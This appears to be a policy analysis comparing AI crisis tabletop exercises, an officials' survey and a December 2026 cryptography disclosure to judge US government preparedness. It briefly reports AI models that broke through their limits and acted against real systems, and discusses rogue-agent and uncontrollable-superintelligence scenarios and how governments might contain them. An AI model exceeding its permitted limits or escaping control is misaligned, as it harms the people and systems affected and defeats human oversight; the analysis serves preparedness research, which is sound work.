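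No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams did pause before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often went better. Teams may have been unwilling to delay later partly because the game was about to end and they had little to lose by gambling. A real president would have to live with the result. The games are therefore weak evidence that leaders would behave so recklessly, but they do suggest that an agreement to pause is easier to reach before anyone is close to winning.

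Government players were usually slow to act, and reacted to problems instead of preventing them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. Because the game assumes this disadvantage, its results support RAND's finding that governments are poorly prepared less than they appear to, though the players' failure to overcome the disadvantage is still interesting.

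RAND's players assume that national politics stays roughly as it is, whereas Intelligence Rising has a US election every two turns. Facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted trust and existing agreements. They also noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's, so caricature may partly explain the result. Still, whichever party wins, a foreign government has less reason to accept an agreement that the next president might abandon.

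The study's biggest limitation for anyone interested in government is who played. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and students among the groups that arranged games, but no government departments. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Many groups heard about the game by word of mouth, and five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

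Facilitators also filled in a written form for only 17 games, so many of the patterns depend on memory. The three had helped design the game, regularly exchanged lessons and then wrote the study, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They mostly describe how often something happened with phrases like "quite a few games". RAND's counts of runs are more precise, though RAND held far fewer runs of each scenario.

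### What a committee and opposing teams can each detect

RAND's Robot Insurgency players had to guess whether China would cooperate while American forces moved towards Taiwan. If another team had played China, they could have asked it to cooperate and found out whether it believed them. They might also have received an offer they hadn't considered, or discovered that the other team had been spying on them since the first turn.

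How realistic a team's answer is depends on its players, though. Most Intelligence Rising players came from Europe or the United States, and many were more comfortable playing Western governments and companies. They tended to portray China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. That may be accurate, but the games mainly show what Western players think China would do. An opposing team can still reveal when a plan depends on the other side behaving in one particular way.

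Adding teams leaves room for less detail about how governments make decisions. A team is most often two or three people, and it gets two policy actions to cover about two years of government. If the US team tries to nationalise an AI company, the facilitator may ask for a dice roll that represents opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. A RAND committee would have to ask which law allowed the takeover, which department would run the company, and whether its engineers would stay.

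Intelligence Rising could hardly confirm or refute RAND's finding that players lacked plans and tools, because its players can attempt an action without knowing whether the government has any real means to carry it out.

### Five futures in Ottawa

About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarises the discussions. Participants considered five possible situations in 2030 and what governments should do about each, rather than acting as a cabinet or responding to an attack.

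AI had barely improved in one scenario, and in another it was advanced but short of AGI. The remaining scenarios involved superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) controlled by several rivals, by one company or country, or by nobody. The organisers chose mostly extreme scenarios because they thought governments neglected them. The overall finding that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years was therefore close to a premise of the workshop.

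In the discussions, participants expected the spread of existing systems to transform national security even in the scenario where AI had stalled. They worried that many services would come to depend on the same systems, giving an adversary a single point to attack. RAND's two-hour simulated crises are poorly suited to examining such slow change.

The group that discussed an uncontrollable superintelligence had several of the same ideas as the Robot Insurgency players, including electromagnetic pulse attacks, backup systems, and trying to understand what the AI wanted. Its members recognised that disabling electronics worldwide could cause mass starvation. The two sets of players may have come up with these ideas independently, since the Ottawa workshop and the first Robot Insurgency runs took place around the same time. But the Ottawa participants had read a background paper, so some of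 the ideas could have come from the organisers.

Participants reacted very differently to American and Chinese control of a single superintelligence. The group considering American control debated possible benefits and identified nuclear war as the main risk, perhaps because a rival would attack before it fell too far behind. The group considering Chinese control identified no benefits, and some called it the worst possible outcome. Some participants relied on the United States being Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that relationship, they suggested hoping to stay on good terms with the United States.

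After watching many races end in conflict, the Intelligence Rising facilitators had instead become more willing to accept China winning, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. Neither group had special knowledge of what Beijing would do with superintelligence. Their disagreement suggests that views about a Chinese lead depend heavily on whether people compare it with an American lead or with a war.

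Besides the no-regret actions that Robot Insurgency players looked for, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to make some "necessary bets". These are measures that matter mainly in one scenario but would take too long to arrange once it arrived, such as an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. They consider the burden of acting now relatively modest. However, some of their bets conflict. Removing regulatory barriers to speed up AI adoption makes sense if AI stalls, but international limits on adoption may be needed in their scenario of advanced AI short of AGI. A government would have to choose between these policies, or at least decide which uses of AI each one covered.

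### Where the results agree and clash

| Exercise | Players | Rules | Agreement with RAND's American runs | Clash or difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European exercises | Senior officials in three countries | One cabinet, two turns | Governments need their own technical expertise and a clearer picture of weak infrastructure | Officials argued about whether there was a crisis and how to act against a company they had backed |
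| Intelligence Rising | Mostly people with an interest in AI, with no government groups listed | Rival teams, secret choices and dice | Fear of a rival's lead encourages aggressive action | Leads often disappeared, and teams broke agreements |
| Ottawa workshop | Officials, researchers and industry representatives | Discussion of five futures, without a cabinet to simulate | Governments need backups and international arrangements before a crisis | Slow adoption could matter as much as a sudden breakthrough |

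The most consistent concern across the exercises was that governments depend on AI companies for information. European officials encountered this problem directly, and Ottawa participants wanted international monitoring of AI capabilities and legal protection for people who report incidents. The Intelligence Rising facilitators concluded that governments need a technically informed view that doesn't depend on company lobbying. Many of these people already took AI risk seriously, so their agreement doesn't show what experts in general think. But the concern came up in exercises with very different rules, and it doesn't depend on predictions about how China would behave.

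The most important difference between the findings is over cooperation. All four Robot Insurgency groups considered international cooperation vital against a rogue AI, while Intelligence Rising teams often cheated on their agreements. The Intelligence Rising teams were in a race that each still hoped to win, which helps reconcile the two results. If AI agents were attacking both the United States and China, neither country would gain much by letting them spread, so the two might well share information about the attack even if neither trusted the other to stop developing AGI. Cooperation would be much harder if one government thought it could capture the agents and use them.

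## Whether the US government had plans and options ready

The most cited result of the Day After AGI exercises is that players facing a sudden AI crisis found few plans or tools ready. Most of the evidence for this is what players in a two-hour exercise believed the government had. Other evidence now includes a survey of current and former officials and a real security scare in December 2026.

### What players and RAND authors said

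The strongest wording comes from Robot Insurgency. Players wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised machines. Smith and colleagues write that the players thought the country "had not done the thinking or built the capabilities" needed to write or carry out such a plan.

That covers only one plan for one kind of response, which is much narrower than saying the government has no plans for AI crises. The wording is also the analysts' summary, and they don't say how many groups or players agreed. Most of the players were analysts, so many of those judging the government's preparations probably had no firsthand knowledge of them.

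The serving officials weren't necessarily the best people to know whether plans existed, either. Smith and colleagues' list of invited departments leaves out Homeland Security, which works with the owners of critical infrastructure, and Justice, whose lawyers advise on what the government may do. If a plan for disconnecting a water system existed, someone from Homeland Security would be more likely to know about it than someone from State.

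Players had some options because RAND gave them courses of action before the discussion. Much of their difficulty was in telling whether those options would work. Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with "more carefully developed" courses of action, so part of the problem may have been that the first versions were sketchy. Real staffs with a few days might have developed better options, or found that there weren't any.

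RAND authors called for plans before most of these players did. In March 2025, before RAND had finished the Robot Insurgency runs, Mitre told senators that the government should think through contingencies in advance and "have plans ready". He was giving advice and didn't describe any search for existing plans. The same year, Joel Predd wrote a working paper titled *Riding the Coming Wave: The Urgent Need for Contingency Plans for AGI Futures*. Smith and colleagues cite it for the view behind the exercises, that US policy on AGI will mostly develop through crises.

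Predd's argument doesn't depend on the exercises, but it means that RAND's researchers already thought plans were missing when they set out to ask which playbooks needed writing. In October 2025, the month the Robot Insurgency report came out, two of its authors and other RAND researchers published an outline of one such playbook, a response plan for loss of control.

### Four kinds of gap

A government can be unprepared in at least four ways. Suppose attackers take over delivery robots in a large city. Officials might not know which robots the attackers control, or they might know but have no way to stop the robots. The manufacturer might be able to switch the robots off, but officials might lack the legal power to make it. Or officials might have the facts, the means and the power, but lose the first day because nobody has decided who should call the manufacturer.

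The remedies differ a lot. Officials can write and rehearse a plan in a few months for little money. A new legal power usually requires Congress, and a new government capability can take years to build. Some facts can't be known beforehand, such as who is behind an attack that hasn't happened yet, though the government can get better at finding them out quickly.

The table sorts the main gaps that players reported into these four kinds. RAND doesn't sort them this way, and some entries could go in more than one column. A dash means no clear example stands out.

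| Scenario | Facts | Government capabilities | Legal authority | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | Whether the claims about AGI were true, and whether a lead would last | Technical verification and rapid analysis of AI threats | – | A framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | Who was responsible, which machines were vulnerable, and what side effects emergency measures would have | Targeted shutdown, analysis of AI agents, secure communications, backups | Rules for using force against AI agents | Public messages, diplomatic contacts, shutdowns |
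| Viral Uplift | How much AI changes biological threats | Early warning and medical countermeasures | – | Thresholds for deterrence and escalation |
| European cyber crisis | How risky the AI model was, and how exposed infrastructure was | Independent technical expertise | – | Thresholds for declaring a crisis, and international arrangements |
| Economic scenarios | – | Safety nets that could cope with very rapid job losses | – | – |

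The legal column is almost empty, which probably reflects RAND's method more than American law. Notetakers look for key issues, government capabilities and playbooks, which correspond fairly well to facts, capabilities and plans, but they have no category for legal powers. Smith and colleagues count rules of engagement as playbooks, although who may order an attack on a commercial data center is partly a legal question. Players also had no time to look up statutes.

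### Existing plans and powers

Finding out what the government has ready would take a review of its plans and powers, some of which may be classified. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) found no resource that systematically matches a wide range of AI crises with what a government would need in each. The work they did find tends to cover one kind of threat in depth. Their examples include a 2024 review by Wasil and colleagues of the federal government's ability to detect and respond to AI-related threats, and RAND's outline for loss of control. They also cite the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as an example of governments updating their incident-response plans.

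Mengesha and colleagues propose filling the gap with a method that defence and homeland security planners already use. Planners collect very different scenarios and ask which government capabilities would help in many of them, rather than trying to predict the most likely crisis. The study covers loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each, the researchers chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the outcome, and looked for scenarios covering all eight combinations.

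A rater then takes one government capability and one scenario and judges whether the capability meets a need in that scenario, whether a generally competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. If the capability is relevant, the rater also scores its effectiveness and its side effects from one to three.

The team assessed 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list and judged that all but one of the 13 would generally need preparation before a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government missing just one of those 12 could fail. Biological and cyber crises looked more manageable, because existing institutions could improvise some of what they needed.

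This fits the Robot Insurgency players' pessimism about uncontrolled agents. But the raters were the researchers, no capability had more than two ratings, and Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the results as tentative. They also had in mind a generic competent government rather than the United States. Their pilot is some evidence that a government couldn't handle such a crisis by improvising, but it can't show how much the US government has prepared.

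It also gives a reason to be careful with playbooks. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios behind a federal list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. A government that wrote one playbook for each RAND scenario could likewise be unprepared for a crisis that differed from those scenarios.

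Predd's case for contingency plans holds despite this objection if the plans focus on decisions common to many crises, such as which agency leads and how it reaches the AI companies. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend starting there, by naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking the government's existing contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allies. Both steps would cost little. Coordination ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. But when they counted only measures that could decide the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing a system already in use qualified in 32 percent.

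Some newer laws should give governments better information. California's law on advanced AI has applied since January 2026, and New York's applies from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that incident reporting requirements depend on whoever receives the report being able to trace the cause, contain the damage and repair it. Without that ability, the recipient mostly just learns about the problem earlier.

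### What officials told a survey

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, is a better source on officials' views. It ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people. About 97 of them (87 percent) were serving or had served in the US government, compared with 17 in the Robot Insurgency runs. Those respondents had a median of ten years in government, and their former posts included under secretary and major general.

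The sample is still far from representative. IST sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered $150 for completing the survey. More than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who already consider AI important. RAND's recruitment has the same problem. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

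Respondents were asked to choose the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats from a list. The most common choices were speed of response (59 percent), legal and regulatory frameworks (48 percent), and coordination between government and business (38 percent). The wording presupposes that there are gaps, much as RAND's research questions do, so the answers are better evidence of which gaps respondents thought were most significant than of how well prepared the government is overall.

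Nearly half of the respondents chose "legal and regulatory frameworks" as a gap, though RAND's reports hardly mention gaps of this kind. The players may not have thought of them, or their comments about law may have ended up under other headings. The phrase is also broad, so some respondents may have meant emergency powers to shut down a data center, and others ordinary rules for testing AI models before release. Speed is also hard to classify, because a government can be slow when it lacks facts, tools, powers or a plan.

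Asked an open-ended question about the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, one survey respondent answered, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Others wrote that the government lacked the expertise and independent tests to check AI companies' claims. Cybersecurity Dive treated this as one of the survey's key findings. Players in Two Moonshots had the same problem when a company claimed to have reached AGI.

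Tkeshelashvili and colleagues make the strongest claim, writing that respondents "were clear that no institutional mechanisms exist" to act on a warning sign of loss of control. This claim is based on optional written answers. The detailed results attribute the concern about loss of control to "a smaller but insistent group", with a similar number of comments about the missing framework. The answers are therefore evidence that some experienced people know of no such mechanism, which supports RAND's claim less strongly than the considered view of 97 current and former officials would.

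In the survey, 42 people with cyber expertise answered a question about whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope. None was highly confident that they could, and 28 percent were somewhat confident. Almost half said it depended entirely on how people had built and set up the system. That is reasonable, and it suggests that some of the most useful preparation has to happen inside companies before an incident.

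The survey isn't fully independent of exercises like RAND's, because the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) used findings from tabletop and crisis exercises to develop the questions. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, IST quotes its lead author as saying that the survey closed before any of the recent loss-of-control incidents happened. In those incidents, which surfaced in July and August 2026, advanced AI models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems.

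The official reactions that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe came mostly after the fact. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Both are normal ways to investigate a company, but neither would contain a model that was still spreading. The executive branch may have done more in private.

A separate survey of 350 foreign policy experts found almost universal agreement that governments are failing to keep pace with AI, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. This judgment is about governing AI in general, and a government could be far behind on regulation and still have a good emergency plan, or the reverse.

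### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The government then faced a real AI-related threat to national security. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error can't remove them, and organisations have to switch to different methods.

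The companies say they told the US government promptly and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. At least one other company learned something before the public did. Tsai (2026) records in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was urgent and that he couldn't give all the details.

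On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) publicly warned operators of the most sensitive US government systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The advisory mentioned recent discoveries by "frontier SI companies", using the administration's name for AI, "Super Intelligence" (SI). Eight large technology companies supported the advice in a joint statement.

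*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on the same day, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages could be true, because replacing cryptography takes years and an adversary can store encrypted data now to read later. But they were hard to reconcile without knowing what the companies had found. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, the kind of encryption the NSA now wanted people to adopt. This added to the confusion, although independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical and it was unrelated to the secret weaknesses.

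Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. Prince advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common kinds of encryption, was affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) relayed a narrower account from the Financial Times. On 5 December the companies and the administration issued coordinated statements to calm the public, and a US official added that nobody needed to hoard food.

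At least two governments examined the discovery. US agencies said their assessment showed no immediate, widespread threat, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026). The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new, was valid and applied to algorithms in current use, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Outsiders have to trust these assessments because the companies are withholding their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries.

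This was an easier problem than the ones RAND gave its players. Mathematicians can check a weakness once they have the details, but no test could have settled whether China's 12-month timetable in Two Moonshots was realistic. The NSA has also employed expert cryptographers for decades. No attacker was known and nobody had died, so officials could work on the problem privately before they said anything. The companies came forward themselves, whereas the company that built the agents in Robot Insurgency might have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

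The government already had a plan for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the advisory came just before a 1 January deadline in CNSA 2.0, the NSA's programme for the transition. The NSA announced CNSA 2.0 in 2022 because of quantum computers, but replacing the old methods also protects against weaknesses that AI discovers. It is the kind of no-regret action that Robot Insurgency players were looking for. Many organisations still have to carry out the plan, so it isn't a complete answer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

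Public communication was the weak part, another gap that Robot Insurgency players had noticed. A joint explanation on 2 December might have prevented some of the confusion that followed, though officials had to avoid giving adversaries useful clues.

The case also shows how outsiders could misjudge the government's preparedness. In November 2026, the government probably knew that AI had found such weaknesses, because the companies had reported them promptly and were already discussing disclosure with officials. A well-informed analyst in a tabletop exercise could still have said that the government had no idea.

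### Which gaps had narrowed

The government's information gap has narrowed a little. The cryptography case shows that leading companies will sometimes tell the government about a dangerous discovery early, and that officials can get it checked. Outside audits could also help in a crisis, but only if officials see the results and have enough expertise to question them. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to check against.

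The change in legal authority is much harder to see. The audit deadlines follow from the White House Accord, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. Caputo and colleagues report that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the Accord when he called on the companies to act responsibly over the cryptographic weaknesses. The companies cooperated, so the episode doesn't show what the government could have done if one of them had refused. The companies also pointed out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and foreign developers have made no such commitments to Washington.

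Planning has improved in one respect, because there is now an obvious person to call. Clayton chairs the administration's AI task force, the "SI Force", which Trump announced in October. Players in RAND's 1995 exercises wanted a similar role, but in the president's own office. A director of national intelligence is well placed to find out what an AI system has done, but disconnecting a power grid or asking governors for help would fall to other departments. Putting someone in charge also doesn't guarantee a communications plan, since the task force had existed for two months when the mixed messages of 2 December went out.

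Government capabilities have probably changed least, because they take the longest to build. The Pentagon has a new steering committee on future AI and a standard framework for assessing models. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues trace both to the defence authorisation act for 2026. The framework might help officials check a company's claims, but neither it nor the Accord's audits would let them find AI agents on private networks, switch off a million machines, or keep talking to each other if the telephone system failed. The players' assessment still looks about right for a crisis like the second turn of Robot Insurgency.

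This progress can't be credited to the exercises. CNSA 2.0 predates the series. The Accord and the task force came after RAND's first reports, but they also followed the summer's loss-of-control incidents and an open letter on AI risk from more than 1,000 people working at leading AI companies, which could easily have mattered more. Officials who played may have started writing plans when they returned to their departments. Showing that would require finding a plan that was written by participants or cites the exercises, and comparing it with what the department had before.
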